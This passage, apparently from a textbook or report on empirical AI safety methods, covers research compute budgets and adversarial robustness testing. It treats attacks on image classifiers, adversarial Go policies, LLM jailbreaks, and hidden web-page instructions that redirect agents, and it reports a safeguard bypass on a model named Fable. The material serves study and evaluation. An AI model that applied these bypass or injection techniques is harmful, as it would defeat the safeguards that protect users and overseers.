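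After the change, a flagged request in the Claude app went to an older model, Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. Through the API, the default was a refusal with a stated reason. An experiment already running at the time would therefore contain some earlier replies that might have been weakened and some later refusals that were clearly marked. The marked refusals are easier to handle because the researcher can count them. Discarding them would be a mistake because it would leave only the prompts that the safeguard let through. It is better to report the refusal rate separately from the model's performance on the requests it answered. Anthropic also rewrote the relevant part of the system card and noted the change, which is a good reason to save a copy of the documentation with the data.

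According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to cut off access to Fable for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. It could not reliably check nationality on the spot, so it disabled the model for everybody. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that the company had 90 minutes to do so. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities, which the government treated as a security threat. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws.

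How much a group loses when an experiment is interrupted depends on the order of the prompts. Suppose a group is comparing how a model responds to confident and doubtful users, and it sends all the confident prompts first. If it loses access to the model halfway through, it has nothing to compare. If it had shuffled the two kinds together, it would have a smaller but usable experiment. Shuffling takes almost no effort, and it also helps keep the group from mistaking a gradual change in the model for a difference between the prompts.

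The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with another filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. A coding score from early June and one from July therefore measure different systems under the same name. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model had also begun to block basic biology questions. Such complaints are weak evidence, as the GPT-4 affair showed, but a group that had saved the model's June replies could test the claim by sending the same prompts again. These events would not have affected a model running on a university's own machines.

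### How much computing power universities have

Most groups run models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which are chips that do many calculations at once. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), academic AI researchers surveyed in 2024 could typically use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of them had no budget for renting computers in the cloud.

Memory determines which models a group can run or fine-tune on four GPUs. Models commonly store each weight in two bytes, so one with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits easily on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes, or two GPUs, plus some working space. One with a trillion weights needs 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 GPUs. Fine-tuning every weight by the usual method takes roughly 16 bytes per weight, so even the eight-billion-weight model needs two GPUs. Researchers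 can fit a large model into less memory by storing each weight less precisely, but this can change how the model behaves, so a paper has to report it.

The typical academic can therefore test small and medium-sized open models but cannot train a frontier one. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) compares two purchases announced in the same week. Princeton was buying 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the best available, and Meta was buying 350,000. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports that only 10% of surveyed scientists had access to the latest hardware.

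It is less clear how much this holds research back. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, reviewed 6,517 papers and found that those using more computing tended to get more citations. Computing may not be the cause, since well-funded groups have other advantages. *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, found more concern about talent and data than about computing. CSET adds that heavy users of computing worried most about access to it. The lower concern about computing makes sense for safety research, where many experiments only run an existing model. Computing is a much tighter limit on studies that train many models or look for very rare failures.

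Shared facilities can provide models and computing power. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs widely used open-weight models and lets researchers examine their internal activity online for free. A European counterpart, eDIF, does the same. A student with a laptop can study the inside of a model too large for any machine in the department, if NDIF hosts it. The pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) allocates computing resources to individual projects. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on earlier US national systems between 2014 and 2023.

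### Access programmes

AI companies also give researchers free use of their models, usually as API credits or seats on a paid plan. This reduces the cost of a study but gives researchers no more access to the model's internals.

*After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes as they stood on September 19, 2026. Six belonged to frontier AI companies, and the rest included the NAIRR pilot and schemes run by universities. Nine specified who could apply, but six didn't specify how long access would last. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gave a term of 365 days, while Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gave none. The length of access matters because referees often ask for extra experiments months after the first ones, and a group whose credits have run out may be unable to do them.

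Seven programmes did not report whether recipients used their access or what resulted. Some published the number of awards, but an award doesn't guarantee that any research takes place. In Lavinda's own case, a company had awarded a 25-seat workspace for a research team, but university policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. Lavinda asked for approval, got an automatic ticket number, and had received no other reply eighteen days later.

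The study is small, mostly American and based on published terms, which may differ from what programmes do in practice. Lavinda has access through one of the ten programmes. A language model helped to code the documents in two separate passes. The passes agreed completely on duration, but they agreed on whether a recipient could start work without further approval for only five of the ten programmes. The finding about duration is therefore fairly solid, while the one about approval is tentative. The unanswered request shows that such a delay can happen, but not how common it is. Lavinda also expected to find many hidden requirements for universities, but reports only three across all ten programmes.

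### A worked budget

Suppose a group wants ten replies from a model to each of 2,000 prompts, or 20,000 replies in all. API companies charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives Fable's launch price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

At $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, a 500-token prompt costs half a cent and a 500-token reply costs 2.5 cents. Each exchange therefore costs 3 cents, and 20,000 of them cost $600. Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and developers generally charge for it. If the model writes 4,000 tokens per reply, the cost rises to 20.5 cents per exchange, or $4,100 for all 20,000.

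With rented chips, the group pays for time:

cost = number of chips × hours × hourly rent

The number of hours is the total tokens generated divided by the tokens generated per second, then by 3,600. Rents and speeds vary widely, so the figures below assume $3 per chip per hour, 1,000 tokens a second for a small model on one chip, and 500 tokens a second for a larger model on four chips. A group should time 100 of its own prompts before relying on these assumptions.

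| Way of running the test | Tokens written per reply | Time on the chips | Cost of 20,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 through the API, short replies | 500 | None | $600 |
| Fable 5 through the API, long reasoning | 4,000 | None | $4,100 |
| Open model, 8 billion weights, one chip | 500 | 2.8 hours | About $8 |
| Open model, 70 billion weights, four chips | 500 | 5.6 hours | About $67 |

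The group also has to score the replies. If it uses Fable, which would read 1,500 tokens of instructions, prompt and reply each time and write 100, scoring costs 2 cents per reply, or $400 in total. For the open models, scoring the replies would cost several times as much as generating them. A sensible group would check on a few hundred replies whether a cheaper model gives the same scores, and would budget for running the experiment two or three times, because the first run usually exposes a mistake.

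The table leaves out labour. A student can start using an API within minutes but may spend days getting a large model to run across four chips. For a test of this size, the student's time could easily cost more than the API.

Studying rare failures can take millions of replies, which raises the cost. Angell and colleagues sampled 3.13 million replies from each chatbot. At 3 cents each, that many replies would cost about $94,000 through Fable's API. A small open model on one rented chip would take about 435 hours to generate them and cost about $1,300, and four chips would finish in less than five days.

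## Testing inputs chosen to cause errors

Once a group has a model, it can search for inputs that make the model fail. Researchers developed the methods for this mostly on image classifiers, because they can measure exactly how much they have altered a picture and easily recognise a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues named these altered pictures "adversarial examples" in 2013. Researchers also learned from these experiments how easily they can overestimate a defence, including their own.

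### What the attacker may do

A study of this kind starts with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that researchers need a threat model to test a claim of robustness properly. An attacker who may change the whole image can always replace a ship with a bird, so researchers must set limits on the attacker before they can fairly call a defence broken.

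The usual limit on changes to a CIFAR-10 image is 8/255. Computers store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by up to 8. The attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, and a picture of a ship still looks like the same ship to a person. Any wrong answer counts as a success. The attacker also knows the model's weights and how its defence works, which researchers call white-box access. This follows an old rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

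Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. It can't exceed clean accuracy, the score on unaltered images, because leaving an image unchanged is also allowed. Nobody can compute it by testing every change, because with 17 options for each of an image's 3,072 values, the number of allowed versions has nearly 3,800 digits. The exact calculation is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020).

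A limit on pixel changes is an unrealistic constraint on attackers. Someone who wants to fool a camera could put a sticker on the object or photograph it from an odd angle. Carlini and colleagues accept this, but they expect a model that fails under such a narrow limit to fail under more realistic ones too. The test is a reasonable first check, but a model that passes it may still be easy to fool in other ways.

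### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "ship" and a negative one means "bird". Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and every weight has size 0.02, some positive and some negative. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change moves the total by only about 0.0006, but they all push it the same way:

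3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93

If the model converts a total s into a probability of "ship" with the common formula 1/(1 + e^−s), a total of 1 gives 73%. After the attack the total is −0.93, which gives 28%, and the answer becomes "bird".

Random noise of the same size causes a much smaller shift because most of its effects cancel out. The typical shift is √3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.035, which is 55 times smaller than the shift from a deliberately chosen change. This is why Szegedy and colleagues could add larger random noise to their digits without causing errors. By the same arithmetic, larger images should be more vulnerable, since the total shift grows with the number of pixels if the weights stay the same size.

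Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work. They tested this by making a single calculated change to each picture. When the change could alter each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, a network that normally read handwritten digits well got 89.4% of them wrong.

### Searching for a damaging change

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, a number used in training that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and anyone with the model's weights can calculate it quickly. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

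The trouble with one big step is that the gradient changes as the picture changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient each time. The attacker starts from a random point within the limit, moves each value by perhaps 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. If a value drifts more than 8/255 from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. In symbols, one step is

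x_new = clip(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss)),

where α is the step size and "clip" is the move back within the limit. It is training in reverse, with the weights fixed and the picture changing to make the loss worse.

### Training on the attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD for defence as well. The group, at MIT, wrote the defender's problem as

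minimise over the weights: the average over images of [the maximum loss over allowed changes].

The attacker solves the inner problem by looking for the most damaging change to each image, and the defender solves the outer one by choosing weights that keep that damage small. In practice, adversarial training alternates between the two. For each batch of training images, the researchers run PGD against the current model, then adjust the weights so that the model classifies the altered images correctly. With seven attack steps per image, this takes roughly eight times as much computing as ordinary training.

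The method depends on PGD finding changes that are close to the worst possible. To check this, the group started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images, but the losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that similar searches won't find anything much worse, though the group acknowledged that a rare, far more damaging change could still exist.

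Their CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The one-step attack reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0%, and 20 steps to 45.8%. The same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered images, so the defence lowered accuracy on them by 7.9 percentage points. It also required a large network. When the researchers trained small ones this way, some gave every picture the same label.

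### Why a failed attack proves little

Defenders have a harder task than attackers because, even when one search for inputs that cause errors fails, a better search might succeed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this an asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

PGD can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The researcher may have chosen a bad step size or stopped too soon. An overconfident model can also defeat it. As the probability of the correct label approaches 100%, the gradient of the usual loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 can cause this. The highest score remains the highest, so the classifier's answers don't change, but PGD no longer has a gradient to follow.

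Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published model. The model classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. A version of PGD with the usual loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, but adding other attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

Suppose a classifier labels 870 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A reduces that number to 570, and attack B, run separately, reduces it to 600.

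| Test | Images still correct | What the group can report |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 870 | Clean accuracy is 87.0% |
| Attack A | 570 | Robust accuracy is at most 57.0% |
| Attack B | 600 | Robust accuracy is at most 60.0% |
| A and B together | 490 | Robust accuracy is at most 49.0% |

B succeeded on 80 images that A had missed, although it looks like the weaker attack. An attacker can try both and use whichever works, so an image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both. Averaging the two results would give 58.5%, which would not measure accuracy against any actual attacker. Further attacks could lower the count of 490 but not raise it, so every figure in the table except the first is an upper bound on accuracy under attack. For one real model, Croce and Hein's best single attack left 31.2% of images correctly classified, and four attacks together left 29.4%.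 The paper that introduced the model had reported 58.6%.

### Defences that hid their gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major conference, that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless, either on purpose or by accident. The group broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

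A simple example is a defence that rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the picture. A very small change usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, but the classifier itself is as easy to fool as before. The researchers ran the picture through the defence normally but calculated the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. The rounded picture is close to the original, so this gradient is accurate enough to guide the attack. Other defences added randomness, which makes any one gradient unreliable, so they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

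Five of the seven defences ended with 5% accuracy or less. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, kept 47%. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding the other groups' systems took five times as long as testing them, which is a practical reason to release code and weights.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient. One is that a one-step attack beats an attack with many steps. Another is that attackers who can't see inside the model do better than attackers who can. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on its changes, which means the attack is faulty, because it should always succeed. Researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a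 False Sense of Security* that a defence can hide its gradients without producing these signs.

Most groups responded to the 2018 result by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested thirteen newer defences and got past every one, even though nearly all had come with adaptive tests. Often the original researchers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how their own defence differed from it.

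One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, made the network's output jump under tiny changes to the picture. Combined with adversarial training, it had a claimed robust accuracy of 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture, which smoothed out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far worse than adversarial training alone would have achieved. Another defence was so random that it misclassified the same unaltered picture 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the picture until the model got it wrong.

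The developers of the defences accepted the results in all but one case, in which the researchers who ran the retest received no reply. The retest used only known techniques, which suggests that the original groups had the tools but not enough motive. A doctoral student who has spent a year building a defence may have little motivation to spend the next month trying to break it, so giving that job to another student seems a simple precaution.

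### A standard attack and a public ranking

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. A month later Croce and Hein, at the University of Tübingen, released AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to adjust. Two are improved versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the model's scores are rescaled. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth makes random changes and keeps the ones that help, so it still works when a defence hides the gradient.

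Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. For all but one model, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The Mądry group's model fell only to 44.0%, close to the original estimate. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, which is compatible with the view of Tramèr and colleagues, since an automatic attack can catch careless evaluations but unusual cases still need someone to think about them.

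Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench ranking on AutoAttack. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run a search while classifying, because standard attacks give unreliable results on them. They also accept results from outsiders who find a stronger attack.

MeanSparse, which ranks second in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, shows why adaptive attacks are necessary. It scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An adaptive attack reduced that to 73.10%, and RobustBench uses the lower figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the score as 75.28% and describes MeanSparse as the most robust model.

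In April 2026 the leading model, trained on an extra 300 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The best robust accuracy in 2021 was 66.56%. Models have improved since 2017, but the best one still misclassifies more than a quarter of these tiny images when they can be altered within a limit that researchers chose for its simplicity. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

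Bunzel calculated how much accuracy the defences lose on ordinary images. The best standard CIFAR-10 classifier gets 99.5% right. The average for 98 robust models was 12.0 percentage points lower than that, and 7.6 points lower than standard models of the same or a similar design. The second comparison is fairer because the first also counts differences in design. Even the leading robust model makes about twelve times as many mistakes on ordinary images as the best standard one, so the defences are a poor choice for a program that nobody has a reason to attack.

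### Certified defences

While an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, a certified defence gives a lower bound because it comes with a proof that no allowed change to a particular picture can alter the model's answer. One method is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each number in the network could take if every pixel varied within the limit. If the model's answer is "ship", the proof is complete when the lowest possible score for "ship" is above the highest possible score for every other class. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones and widen further with each layer, so the proof often fails for pictures that are actually safe.

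When a model is trained so that its robustness can be proved, the proven lower bound on its robust accuracy can be close to the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures, so a stronger attack could lower the measured figure by at most 0.64 percentage points. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, though.

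For larger networks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter of Carnegie Mellon developed a widely used method called randomized smoothing in 2019. The system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A slightly altered picture produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes and the noise has size σ, the answer is safe against any change of length less than

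R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

With noise of 0.25 and a 99% vote, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. A change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image has length √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. The guarantee therefore covers a change of only about 2.7/255 in every value, a third of the usual limit of 8/255. More noise would extend the guarantee but make the pictures harder to recognise.

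The system also has to classify thousands of noisy copies to estimate p for one picture. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists this computation as a drawback, and adds that the guaranteed distances are typically smaller than changes people can't see. Carlini and colleagues point out that a proof covers only the pictures someone has checked. It also covers only the stated kind of change, so it may no longer hold if someone rotates the picture by a few degrees.

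### Go programs that lose to strange play

These weaknesses can persist as systems become more capable. The board game Go is a good test of this, because the best programs play far better than any person and the rules settle who has won. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), including researchers from MIT and Berkeley, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

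An early version of the attack beat the Go program KataGo by getting it to pass too soon, and Go players objected that this relied on a scoring rule people don't normally use. The later attack doesn't depend on that rule. The attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

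KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. In a 2024 study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two of their own. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo against them, and the other replaced the program's network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped the attacks used in training. Newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the version trained on the added positions, 81% against the version trained in alternating rounds, and 78% against the new design. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

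The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings but not the danger of rings in general, which a person can grasp after one explanation. Go is also a favourable setting for defending a program, because the board is fixed and there is a huge supply of practice games. The results are strong evidence that high average skill doesn't by itself make a program reliable in the worst case, though they come from one family of game-playing programs.

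### Is the problem harder with language models?

People agree on what counts as a lost game or a wrong label. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML by four researchers from Anthropic and ETH Zurich, argues that research on language models has lost this advantage and that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Its full title adds that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". The paper's main example is the jailbreak, an input that gets a chatbot to produce content its safeguards should prevent.

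In image tests, the limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel keeps a ship looking like a ship. A language model's harmful answer is harmful however the request is worded, so there is no natural limit on the attacker's input. Some studies even let the attacker fine-tune the model. Research groups that allow attackers to do different things can't compare their defences, and they may also disagree about which answers are harmful.

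Searching for attacks is harder in text than in images because text comes in separate units. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't move a word slightly towards another word, so the gradient is a poor guide. Skilled people still find better attacks than automated searches do. Adversarial training needs new strong attacks at every step, and no group can employ experts to write millions of them, so developers mostly train on attacks they already know about.

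Defences are also hard to evaluate. Many groups score replies with another language model, called a judge model, and a defence that filters text in the same way as the judge will get a nearly perfect score whether or not it works. A chatbot that refuses every request would pass a safety test, so researchers have to measure usefulness too, which is also a matter of opinion. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had broken all twelve language-model defences they retested, most with attack success rates above 90%.

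One of the four objections that Rando and colleagues answer is that the work looks harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They partly accept this, but reply that nobody can measure progress without well-defined problems. Another is that it should be easier to stop jailbreaks than to stop models from misreading images, because certain content is unacceptable in any context. They reply that the same knowledge can take too many forms for anyone to confirm that a model will never express it.

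A third group is content with layers of safeguards that make failure less likely. Rando and colleagues agree that these layers protect users, but they worry that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complicated and secret. The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true on average, but they reply that most models still produce harmful content under a determined attack.

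Given that last concession, the paper's title seems too strong. If breaking a chatbot used to take a beginner ten minutes and now takes an expert a week, most people who would misuse it can no longer do so, even though its worst-case score hasn't changed. That is progress, although it could be lost if an expert publishes the method. The complaint about definitions also applies less to agents. When hidden instructions in a web page or email direct an agent to send an unauthorised message, researchers can check whether it sent one.

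The criticism of evaluation is harder to answer, since researchers have made similar mistakes for a decade even on the simpler picture problem. Rando and colleagues recommend that each paper state whether it aims to expose a real danger or to advance understanding. One convincing failure may be enough to expose a danger, but for work meant to advance understanding they want narrow problems with fixed limits, even artificial ones. For example, a group might let attackers change only a few words in each of a fixed set of requests. Stopping these attackers would not show that a defense works against attackers who can write anything, but other groups could at least check the result and try to beat it.

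## Testing under changed conditions

A model can fail even without an attacker, because the data it is used on differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. It may come from a new camera, another hospital or a later year, and the people using the model may not notice it.

Researchers have three common ways to test how a learned system performs under changed conditions. They can collect a new test set using the same procedure as the old one, corrupt the old test inputs by increasing amounts, or keep whole hospitals, regions or years out of the training data and test on data from those.

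### A new test set by the old recipe

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test pictures for almost ten years, so the high scores might have reflected tuning to those particular pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues at Berkeley (2019) checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tried to change nothing except the pictures. For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr, as the original team had, and kept to pictures uploaded in about the same years. They then paid online workers to select, from grids of 48 pictures, those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the final set had 10,000 pictures.

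Every model did worse on the new pictures. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The group equated this loss with about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points.

Bad luck couldn't explain this, since with 10,000 pictures chance moves a score by only about one point. Overfitting to the old test set was a better candidate. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. In fact they gained slightly more. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

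new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which this comparison would not detect.

The researchers suspected that the pictures themselves were the cause, and used the workers' choices to test this. Nearly all workers select an obvious picture of a teapot, but some pass over a cluttered one. The group built three correctly labelled versions of the new test set from the same Flickr pictures.

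| Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 73% | −11.8 points |

The main results use the 73% version because it is closest to the original set, whose pictures averaged 71%. A detail of how people chose the pictures changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks newer than AlexNet. Claims that a classifier has beaten people on ImageNet depend on details like this one.

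### Damage in graded steps

Researchers who corrupt existing pictures know what they changed and by how much, whereas the Berkeley group couldn't say exactly what made its new pictures harder. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet test pictures, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Because the damage isn't tailored to a particular model, as it would be in a worst-case attack, the test measures average performance. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the same corruptions, because earlier studies had found that a model trained on one kind of blur doesn't necessarily cope with another.

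A model's corruption error on fog, for example, is the sum of its error rates at the five strengths divided by AlexNet's sum. Suppose AlexNet's error rates are 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which add up to 350, and a newer model's are 30%, 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%, which add up to 280. The newer model's corruption error is 280/350, or 80%.

A second score counts only the errors that the fog adds. AlexNet gets 43.5% of undamaged pictures wrong, so fog adds 350 − 5 × 43.5 = 132.5. If the newer model gets 23.9% of undamaged pictures wrong, fog adds 280 − 5 × 23.9 = 160.5, and its relative score is 160.5 / 132.5, or 121%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does, but fog increases its error rate by more.

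ResNet-50, a later network than AlexNet, had an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged pictures and an average corruption error of 76.7%. But the ResNet models did slightly worse than AlexNet on the relative score, so their improvement on damaged pictures came from classifying pictures better in general. Total error is more useful for choosing a classifier for foggy roads, while the relative score is more useful for finding out whether a new design resists fog.

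In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that models robust to synthetic changes in images were often little or no more robust to natural ones. Most techniques for making models robust didn't help with natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

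### Holding out hospitals, regions and years

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which the shifts come from actual uses of machine learning. Each example is labeled with its source, such as a hospital or a country, so researchers can divide the data by source. If they split it at random instead, slides from every hospital would end up in both the training and test sets, and researchers would learn little from the test about how a model performs at a new hospital.

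| Data | Test after the shift | Accuracy | Comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides of possible breast cancer | A hospital absent from training | 70.3% | New slides from the training hospitals | 93.2% |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 32.3% | Same test, with some later images in training | 48.6% |
| Online comments, sorted by toxicity | Worst demographic group mentioned | 56.0% | Average over all comments | 92.2% |
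| Code completion | Unfamiliar projects | 67.9% | Familiar projects | 75.4% |

A model may do worse under changed conditions partly because the new test is harder for any model. For example, a model trained to find heads of wheat in European fields may do badly on fields elsewhere because the wheat there grows more densely. Koh and colleagues therefore trained another model with some images from the test countries included. It scored 63.3% on the same test, against 49.6% for the model without them. Both models were tested on the same fields, so the difficulty of the fields can't explain the gap. For the tumour slides, the comparison uses different slides, so the 23-point drop may partly reflect their difficulty.

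Three training methods designed to handle changed conditions generally did no better than ordinary training. The clearest exception was on online comments, where a method that concentrates on the group for which the model performs worst raised accuracy for that group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues chose datasets where the shift substantially reduced model performance and left out others where it didn't, such as reviews of restaurants and shops by new users. WILDS is good evidence that realistic shifts can make a model perform much worse, but it can't show how often this happens.

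### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. In the best-known medical example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana.

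The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Oddly, its AUC was also lower on each of the two sources alone, at 0.733 for NIH and 0.805 for Mount Sinai.

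The likely reason was that 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A rule that only ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the combined test, though it would be useless for identifying which patients within either hospital had pneumonia.

The group then trained a separate network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient gave strong clues, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. This proved that the X-rays contained information about the hospital, though the pneumonia model might not have used it.

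To find out whether it did, the researchers drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the sources varied.

| Patients with pneumonia in the training data | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at each | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
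| 9.9% at the NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model did about equally well everywhere when the hospital an X-ray came from didn't help predict pneumonia. When it did help, the model's score rose at the hospitals used for training and fell in Indiana. Because the researchers set the pneumonia rate at each training hospital themselves, this is much stronger evidence than the original gap between hospitals. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the pattern appeared whichever training hospital had the higher rate.

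Testing at another hospital won't catch every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and a model could learn to detect the tube. It would then do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis. To catch this, a researcher could score the model separately on patients without tubes.

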